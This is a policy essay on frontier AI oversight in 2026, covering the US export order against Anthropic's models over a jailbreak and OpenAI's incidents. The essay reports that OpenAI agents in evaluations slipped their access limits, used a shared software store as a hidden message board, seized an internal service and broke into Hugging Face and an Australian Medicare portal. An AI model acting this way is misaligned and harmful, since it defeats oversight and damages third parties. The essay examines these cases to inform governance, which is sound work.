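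The only claims left to a company are that the order violates the Constitution or that the agency has gone beyond any power Congress gave it. The second is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. A federal appeals court required it to show that the Commerce Department had plainly violated a clear and specific limit in the statute, and it failed to do so. Under that test, a company in Anthropic's position would have to prove that the government's reading of "export" was obviously wrong. It probably isn't, since a specialist in the field calls that reading plausible.

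Anthropic negotiated, while one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which left little for a judge to vacate. Courts can still matter in such disputes. In a separate case, the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in August a federal judge called its measures against the company "illegal and baseless" (NPR, 2026). But Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon's action since earlier in the year, and few companies can wait months for a judgment while their main product is switched off.

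Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that Lutnick's letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve the letter that makes a licence necessary. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit elsewhere in the Commerce Department that tests models (S&P Global, 2026).

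His answer would be more reassuring if CAISI had published an assessment. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly led to the order.

Members of Congress could demand an explanation but not a reversal. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests supported the finding of risk, whether rival models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead Commerce to lift the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that,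 in their reading, the Act requires before the department identifies a new technology for control. This may have been the best legal point against the order, because it concerned a required step rather than a disputed definition. The members wanted answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the order.

### Executive Order 14409 and GPT-5.6

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which was intended to deal with such models by agreement. Officials had 60 days under the order to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would together choose which partners received it early.

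The Treasury, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, lead the design in consultation with White House and Commerce officials. The Director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", but has no duty to do so.

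Trump's order does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. It also leaves every agency's existing powers intact, which is why Lutnick could impose a licence requirement ten days later without violating it. It gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court, so a developer that thinks a review has lasted too long cannot rely on the 30-day limit there.

OpenAI was the first company to release a major model under this arrangement, before the framework existed. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and began the restricted release on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos. It called the restriction a "short-term step" and said such a process should not become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6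 to the public on 9 July.

As far as the public knows, OpenAI had received no order, so the government did not have to give reasons and OpenAI had nothing to appeal. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down its main rival's best models, so the request can hardly have felt optional. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

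Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI strategy, calls the result a licensing system in all but name, with requirements that nobody knows, including the officials who apply them. He predicted that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard, but it allowed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within two weeks of the restricted rollout without publishing one. He was right that the standard was missing, but officials without one can approve a release as freely as they can refuse it, and outsiders can't tell whether an approval came because the model became safer or because its developer negotiated well.

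### The framework since August

The framework was ready by its 1 August deadline. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials discussed it with developers at a closed meeting on 4 August.

Sources at the White House meetings described parts of the framework to the press. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the text does not clearly define the last two terms. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limit which employees can use it. Open models are exempt, and the framework disclaims any restriction on them once they are released, so the government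 will scrutinize most closely the models it could still withdraw after release. It may have had reasons for exempting open models, such as helping American ones compete with Chinese ones, but it has not given them.

The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By the end of that month, the administration had turned to the voluntary White House Accord. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees this as a shift from government scrutiny before release to what Trump called self-policing.

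On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories, who agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The signatories will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines are public, unlike anything in the August framework, but no official has to decide anything when a company misses one. The power that Lutnick used in June remains available, since he withdrew one set of controls without giving up his claim that he could impose them.

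### The case for acting

The government had good reasons to worry. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that Fable 5 was the same model behind a set of filters. According to Gold, the government believed that the jailbreak gave Fable users the capabilities of Mythos. If so, anyone with an account could have used one of the strongest hacking tools available. Anthropic denied this, and later evidence mostly supports its position, but officials could not have been certain on 12 June.

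*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two ways to decide when a model needs control. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask how much the model adds to what an attacker can already get elsewhere. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous capability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the capability-based approach, because nobody can "un-export a capability" once it has spread, and proof that a model adds something new may come too late.

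The order fits neither approach very well. If officials were asking what Fable added beyond other models, they needed to compare them, and when Anthropic did so, it found almost no difference for the reported technique. If a dangerous capability was enough to justify an order, GPT-5.5 and others should have prompted the same letter, yet Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to send one. The order makes most sense as a precaution while officials found out whether the jailbreak went further than Amazon had shown. That could justify a short halt on thin evidence, but Lutnick imposed the halt "until further notice".

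The government's best defence is that it had no better instrument. Congress had passed no law for halting a dangerous model. The executive order depended on the developer's consent, and if Sacks is right, officials had asked for it and did not receive it. Just Security concedes that without broader safety rules, Commerce might have no alternative to private, one-off letters. Mayer Brown identifies a more open route within export law, a temporary control category in which the bureau could publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Every developer would then have known the thresholds, but the bureau would first have had to work them out, which it probably couldn't have done in an evening.

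So the lack of a law is a better excuse for what officials did on the first weekend than for what they did afterwards. By 26 June they had had two weeks to study the jailbreak, and they could have written down what they had found and what they wanted. It was reasonable to keep the technique secret while it still worked, but that was no reason to keep the standard of proof or the length of the order secret.

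### How the order measures up

Of the four specifications, the order comes closest to meeting the one for a decision maker. Lutnick signed the letter, and everyone knew whose decision it was, but it was less clear who could end the order. The House members had to ask who in the administration would decide whether to restore access, and Gizmodo reports that Trump himself refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption. In the GPT-5.6 case, the public never learned which official had made the request. Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, but nobody is assigned to decide whether it is safe enough to release.

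The order fails almost completely on evidence. Lutnick stated a legal risk without giving the facts behind it, and Anthropic had to infer the technical problem from a conversation and a report it believed was the right one. No published rule settled whether the government had to show that the model was dangerous or Anthropic had to show that it was safe. In practice the burden fell on Anthropic, because its models stayed off until officials were satisfied, but it did not know what would satisfy them.

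Export law was a poor match for the problem because it divides users by nationality, while a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Lutnick could not use it to order Anthropic to repair a classifier, restrict cybersecurity requests or monitor suspicious accounts more closely, any of which might have reduced the risk while leaving the model available for other work. He could only demand a licence, and because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, that demand also took the models away from the people who defend computer systems. A group of security experts protested in an open letter that their loss of access made the country less safe.

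Lutnick imposed the order, judged Anthropic's response and withdrew the controls himself, and no one independent had to examine his reasons at any stage. People who thought Fable 5 was too dangerous also had no way to contest its return. If the new classifier had been inadequate, the same closed process would have hidden that mistake too.

### Strong and arbitrary powers

The problem with the government's power over Anthropic was less its strength than how few rules governed it. A power is strong if its holder can act quickly, against the developer's wishes and with serious consequences. It is arbitrary if its holder can choose whether to use it without having to meet a stated condition or justify the choice to anyone else.

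An official can have strong power to halt a model without having wide discretion over when to use it. Suppose a law let a named official shut down any model within an hour once testers had shown that a jailbreak unlocked a listed capability, but required her to give written reasons and defend them before a judge within days. She would have as much immediate power as Lutnick had, and more in some respects, because she could also cut off American users and would not depend on a doubtful reading of "export". But she couldn't shut down a model because the president disliked its maker. By contrast, the request to OpenAI had no known legal force and no known criteria, yet it kept GPT-5.6 from the public for two weeks.

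In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is partly self-interest, since a company gains from predictable rules, but the public gains too. A developer that knows the test can fix problems before release, and an official who applies a published test can answer the charge of favouritism. Lutnick could not easily answer that charge, because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order, and no rival had received a similar letter. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but nobody could rule that out without a published standard.

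A government can publish a standard without revealing how to attack anything. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long stated the encryption key length that triggers control, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A comparable threshold for AI would be harder to set, because nobody can measure a model's hacking skill as exactly as the length of a key. But even a rough threshold would have given Anthropic something to test Fable 5 against before 9 June.

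## What happens when nobody has the authority to act?

The Commerce Department kept Fable 5 off the market for nineteen days in June 2026. During that time, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, and agents in an OpenAI test took control of a service inside the company's research network. OpenAI had not noticed the break-in and did not yet understand what was happening on its network. The US government could stop a finished product over a jailbreak, but no official was responsible for knowing what unfinished models were doing or for stopping them.

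### From the first signs to Hugging Face

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In May, agents in training faced tasks they could not complete with the access OpenAI had given them. Some looked for ways around the restrictions, and others began using a shared software store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw some of this activity but did not understand its significance.

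On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. They advised that the run did not have to stop. On-call responders, rather than executives, therefore made the earliest known decision about whether to intervene.

The shared service crashed on 4 July. Responders found the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, told the software's maker about the flaw and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board, although their on-call staff had identified it on 27 June.

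Agents had internet access again on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials, found that they matched, and realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation that day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, a research prototype it had never meant to release.

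Before 20 July, only people inside OpenAI could have halted the agents. Hugging Face could defend its servers but could not switch off the machines attacking them. The export power that Commerce had used against Anthropic would have helped little, because it restricts who receives a model and OpenAI had not given this model to anyone outside the company.

Two outside nonprofits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident afterwards and published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in May and the advice of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff had their best chances to act sooner. OpenAI covers both in its technical report and concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI (2026) named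 its own Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group to formally review the incident.

OpenAI also chose what to disclose. In September it confirmed that another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, but only after Reuters had reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI's denial covered only pressure from its lawyers. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That was fair, but a company does not need a standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have taken over the site.

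### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not know that anything had happened.

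Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach while searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs, and that its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September. Critics faulted OpenAI for not raising the breach at that meeting, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays an investigation by Guardian Australia.

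At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

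Those officials learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about it for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least another 29 without telling Australia. For the last nine days, the news stayed within Services Australia. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a legal deadline for notification would shorten the second. The last delay was the Australian government's own failure, and the remedy is to make an official responsible for receiving such notices at a monitored address.

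Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney; Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

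The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The committee could question Kwon in public but could not order OpenAI to do anything. Services Australia could repair its portal. The government set up a task force and began examining whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It was still considering whether to require companies to report such incidents, and now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Most of the detailed timeline became public only on 23 November, when a minister released almost 100 pages of messages at a senator's request.

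### What the existing bodies could do

Neither of the government institutes that test frontier models, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, is a regulator. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release, and reports what it finds. It cannot demand access or order a halt. AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI cites AISI's finding that such models could increasingly sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. AISI was right about what the model could do, but it could at most have advised OpenAI on whether to keep a particular evaluation running.

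CAISI also depends on developers' consent, and in June it had trouble doing its own work. Hyperdimensional reports that senior officials dismissed a new director, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. Most of the remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period and could not talk to other agencies. These reports seem at odds with Kessler's testimony to Congress about CAISI's part in the order against Anthropic.

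The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger legal powers. It can demand documents and ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. But it needs reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to, so it usually starts from events that are already known. State attorneys general are in a similar position. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, about six weeks after the attack, and others asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

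The newest federal group is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its task is to coordinate federal work on AI. Trump did not specify what authority it would have. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing giving it a role in enforcing the voluntary accord that six companies signed the week before. The FTC's chairman is one of its leaders, but he brings only the powers his agency already had.

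The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. If that period runs from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027, but a later official start would move it. The report's questions include whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. They also include how agencies could respond better with their existing authority, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). As far as is publicly known, the Force has published no findings yet. If it had existed in June and been told about OpenAI's agents, it could have called a meeting about them.

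### Why no developer can slow the others

As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, each company can slow only its own work. A developer that pauses out of caution while its rivals continue may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can trap companies that all understand the danger. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. If they make the same choice, each earns 6 from its business. If only one continues, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Each developer that continues also creates a risk of disaster that costs A and B 3 each on average. The results are as follows.

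| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A continues** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (7 instead of 6) or continues (0 instead of −1). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 0, although each would have had 6 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More information about the risk does not resolve it, because both developers already know every number in the table.

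An authority that could punish both developers would change the result. Suppose it imposes a 2-point fine on any developer that continues. If its rival pauses, a developer now gets 5 by continuing, which is less than the 6 it gets by pausing. If its rival continues, it gets −2 by continuing, which is less than the −1 it gets by pausing. Both developers therefore prefer to pause, so if the threat is credible, the authority never collects the fine.

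The trap depends on how large the risk is. In the example, a developer that continues always gains 4 in business and loses 3 through added risk to itself. If that loss were 5, each developer would pause without any authority, and if it were zero, neither would have a reason to pause and there would be no problem to solve. So people who disagree about whether developers are racing against their own interests may just disagree about the size of this loss. The table also includes only the two companies. Harm to the public gives an authority a reason to act even where both developers would be content to continue.

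Unlike the two companies in the table, real companies make this choice repeatedly and can see some of what their rivals do. The voluntary pauses of 2026 show that a developer will sometimes stop first, at least for a few weeks. Longer pauses are harder, partly because developers have already committed money. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August.

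A national authority could fine only the companies within its reach, and the same table applies to countries. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has acknowledged that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. But rivals have sometimes cooperated. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites.

Competition between developers explains the two incidents less well than it explains why nobody slows down for long. No competitor forced OpenAI to keep an evaluation running on 27 June, and a day's halt would have done it little harm. Competition may have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI acknowledged that the strict controls it added afterwards came "at the cost of research velocity". But the immediate failure was that staff who had noticed the message board had not made its importance clear to the people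 in charge.

### The case for creating no new authority

People who oppose a new authority can find support in both chronologies. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach itself, and it is hard to see how a regulator would have done so. OpenAI also started containing its agents the same day it found they were linked to the Hugging Face attack. Information Age reports that by October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations. No government had those records, and few could match that effort.

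One alternative is liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to be careful without requiring an official to decide in advance what careful means. This could work reasonably well for Hugging Face, which knew it had been attacked, could add up its losses and learned the attacker's identity within days of its announcement. It works badly for Medicare, because Australia could not sue over a breach it had not noticed, and since the agent apparently took no patient records, damages might be too small to change OpenAI's behaviour. A disaster, by contrast, could cost more than any company can pay. Criminal law is also hard to apply, because hacking offences generally require intent and no human directed the agents' individual steps.

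Another option is to add a duty to report incidents and leave enforcement to existing agencies. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, and such a duty would probably have removed most of the 29 days in which it knew about the Medicare incident but did not report it. The benefit is less certain for the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the compromise of 5 July at once, an agency would have had two days to ask it to delay restarting the evaluations. OpenAI could have refused, and the attack began four days after the restart.

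A power to forbid the restart might not have been enough either. An official who knew only what OpenAI's incident leaders knew on 6 July could have looked at the repairs and approved the restart. It might have helped to have a rule that nobody may resume a test after such a compromise until the developer has explained how it happened, and that an outsider has the right to question the staff who handled the earlier alert. OpenAI would then have had to ask those staff about 27 June. But this judgement is made with hindsight, and the outsider might have missed the significance of the message board too.

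Premature rules also have drawbacks. Hyperdimensional, an essay by a former White House adviser, accepts that the government must do something about catastrophic risk but warns that a standard written in June could be irrelevant by September. Developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. The essay also argues that companies learn how to make safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use them, and that reserving the best models for a few approved organisations would concentrate power.

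These are good arguments against holding back releases without a clear standard, but they are weaker here because neither incident involved a release. Halting an internal evaluation for a week takes nothing away from customers, so by the earlier formula weaker evidence can justify it. A harder objection is that a new authority might have lacked the competence to act well. If created in June, it would have belonged to the same government that had reportedly ordered its own AI testers to stop work, and it would have needed expert staff whom that government had shown little sign of keeping.

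The Trump administration holds that regulation must not stifle AI development. El Cronista reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, although some industry leaders have asked for it. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". A national halt could make everyone less safe if slowing American developers simply let a less careful country take the lead. But OpenAI's refusal to stop on 27 June did not give the United States a lead over anyone, and when the company finally shut the model down, it gave up a prototype it had not planned to sell.

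Clayton expects AI rules to come from dialogue with the industry, and cites the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as models because they worked with financial firms to develop ways of measuring risk. Yet the Federal Reserve can also order a bank to end an unsafe practice, and the SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares. Financial firms know about these powers when they talk to the agencies, but OpenAI needed no one's permission to restart its evaluations on 7 July.

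## Who should make the decision?

Congress could give the power to halt a frontier model to a federal agency under one administrator, to a commission that votes, or to national security officials. It could also turn to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules under government supervision. Another option is competing independent verifiers, private bodies that the government licenses to check developers against a standard. Most proposals leave out who would appoint or dismiss the people in charge, so the table takes those details from the closest existing American institution or, for verifiers, from how the proposed market would work.

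| Decision maker | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Who pays | Who signs | Who answers for failing to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator (aviation regulator) | President, with Senate approval | President | Congress, largely from aviation taxes | The administrator | The administrator, to the President and Congress |
| Commission (FTC) | President, with Senate approval | President | Congress, partly from fees | A majority of members | The members jointly |
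| Self-regulatory organisation (FINRA) | Member firms elect some directors; the board picks the rest | The board, or the SEC for misconduct | Member firms | A hearing panel | Directors and officers, to the SEC |
| Independent verifiers | Their owners, under a government licence | The government, by withdrawing the licence | Developers | The verifier | The verifier, through its licence or in court |
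| National security officials (NSA) | President, with Senate approval | President | Congress, through a secret budget | The director | The director, mostly in closed hearings |

### One administrator

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed that the government regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computation would need outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws because he feared that rules written too early would miss the real dangers. He now considers the dangers clear enough to regulate directly, and Anthropic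 has published a more detailed version of the plan, its Advanced AI Framework, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

OpenAI had released its own plan, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, eight days earlier. It builds on existing arrangements such as CAISI's pre-release tests. But the evaluator in that plan cannot block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out, so the developer would still decide whether to deploy.

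A single administrator has the advantage that everyone knows whose decision it is. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA, then under Michael Whitaker, grounded 171 of the aircraft the next day and within three weeks barred Boeing from expanding production. But a single administrator can also be easy to remove. In September 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX, and Elon Musk, who owns SpaceX and now also an AI developer, called for Whitaker to resign. Whitaker left on the day President Trump took office in January 2025, with more than three and a half years of his five-year term remaining. He did not blame Musk, but his term would not have protected him, because a president can dismiss an FAA administrator at will.

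David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, called Amodei's proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He expects models to wait a long time for approval while China, which would not accept the same constraints, moves ahead. The comparison overstates the caseload, since a licence office serves millions of drivers and an AI agency would deal with a handful of developers. But administrators do have an incentive to delay. One who approves a model that causes a disaster will probably lose her job, but few people will notice if she holds back a useful model for three months.

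She might therefore be too cautious when the White House is indifferent and too lenient when it wants a model released. Amodei asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". But his essay gives the power to "the government" without naming an office or describing the protection. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) rejects a regulator controlled by the White House and prefers independent standards and auditing.

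### A commission

A commission spreads the decision among several people, which should reduce mistakes if the members err independently. If five independent members are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But members of an AI commission would probably rely on the same few tests. If a test misses a dangerous capability, all five will miss it, and voting will not correct the mistake. A commission is more useful where members agree on the evidence but differ over how much risk to accept, because outsiders can see from a published dissent what the disagreement was about.

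Commissions also used to have some protection from the President. Congress gave members fixed terms and allowed their dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. Trump later dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC over policy disagreements. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for him in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* concludes that Congress may no longer protect members of a commission in this way if it exercises executive power. An order to halt a model would almost certainly count as executive power.

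The Court left some room for exceptions. It did not let Trump dismiss a member of the Federal Reserve's board, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. But in May 2025 it had described the Fed as "uniquely structured", with roots in the country's first national banks, and a new AI commission would not have that history. A more promising exception appears in a passage quoted by the National Law Review, where Chief Justice Roberts accepts that the rule need not cover an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A panel that only tests models and publishes its findings might qualify, although no court has considered one.

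If its members aren't protected from dismissal, a commission mostly offers collective judgement. Unlike a single administrator, it can also be unable to act because it lacks a quorum or its vote is tied. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed a member, and it could not decide cases for most of that year. A 2–2 vote on a dangerous model would also prevent a decision, and the model would keep running while each side blamed the other.

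### FINRA and the limits on private power

Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under the terms TechCentral reports, the body would have a majority of independent experts on its board and would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also told Axios that he wanted the body to be able to coordinate an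 industry-wide slowdown (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm that wants to trade securities for the public generally has to join. FINRA receives no tax money and charges its members fees based largely on their revenue, staff and trading. Its board must have more public directors than industry directors.

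FINRA's authority depends on the SEC, which must approve most changes to its rules. If FINRA accuses a firm of misconduct, a hearing panel decides the case. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also remove a FINRA officer or director who, without reasonable justification, fails to enforce the rules. Few of the proposals for AI include a similar removal power, although it is the most direct way to hold officials accountable for failing to act.

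The best case for this design is that it combines speed with expertise. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends it on the grounds that conventional federal rulemaking is too slow for frontier AI, although a year earlier the same outlet published an argument for abolishing such bodies as unaccountable. An essay in Lawfare recommended the design in April as a way to solve the collective action problem, since one set of rules would bind every developer. Companies may also police each other sincerely when one firm's accident would hurt them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects and grades their plants. The institute has a good reputation, but it works alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down.

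FINRA's failures tend to involve doubts about what it has the authority to regulate. A review it commissioned found that between 2003 and 2005 at least five sources warned it that certificates sold by the financier Allen Stanford might be fraudulent. Staff doubted that the certificates counted as securities, so they did not pursue the matter far enough. The fraud continued until 2009 and cost investors billions of dollars.

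Under the US Constitution, a private body may help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final say. FINRA tried to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC reviewed it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that this was probably unconstitutional. It let FINRA's hearing continue but barred an immediate expulsion. The court did not decide Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's officials exercise government power without a proper government appointment.

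Morgan (2026) takes that broader view in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, he concludes that FINRA itself is unlawful because "the presidency can't be privatized". Courts have not gone that far. In June 2025 the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund because a federal agency made the final decisions. But *Slaughter* strengthens the general argument that whoever exercises executive power must answer to the President.

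The Cato Institute (2026) points out that a private regulator with little government supervision is unaccountable and may be unlawful, while close supervision brings back the delays and procedures that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. For AI, this problem is worst in an emergency. If a model has to be stopped within an hour, a self-regulatory organisation may have to wait for a public official to approve the order, and it would be simpler for the official to issue it directly. Self-regulation is much better suited to routine work such as writing test methods and checking records.

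### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a few weeks, the government seemed likely to adopt something like Hassabis's plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator reporting to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 relays an account that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

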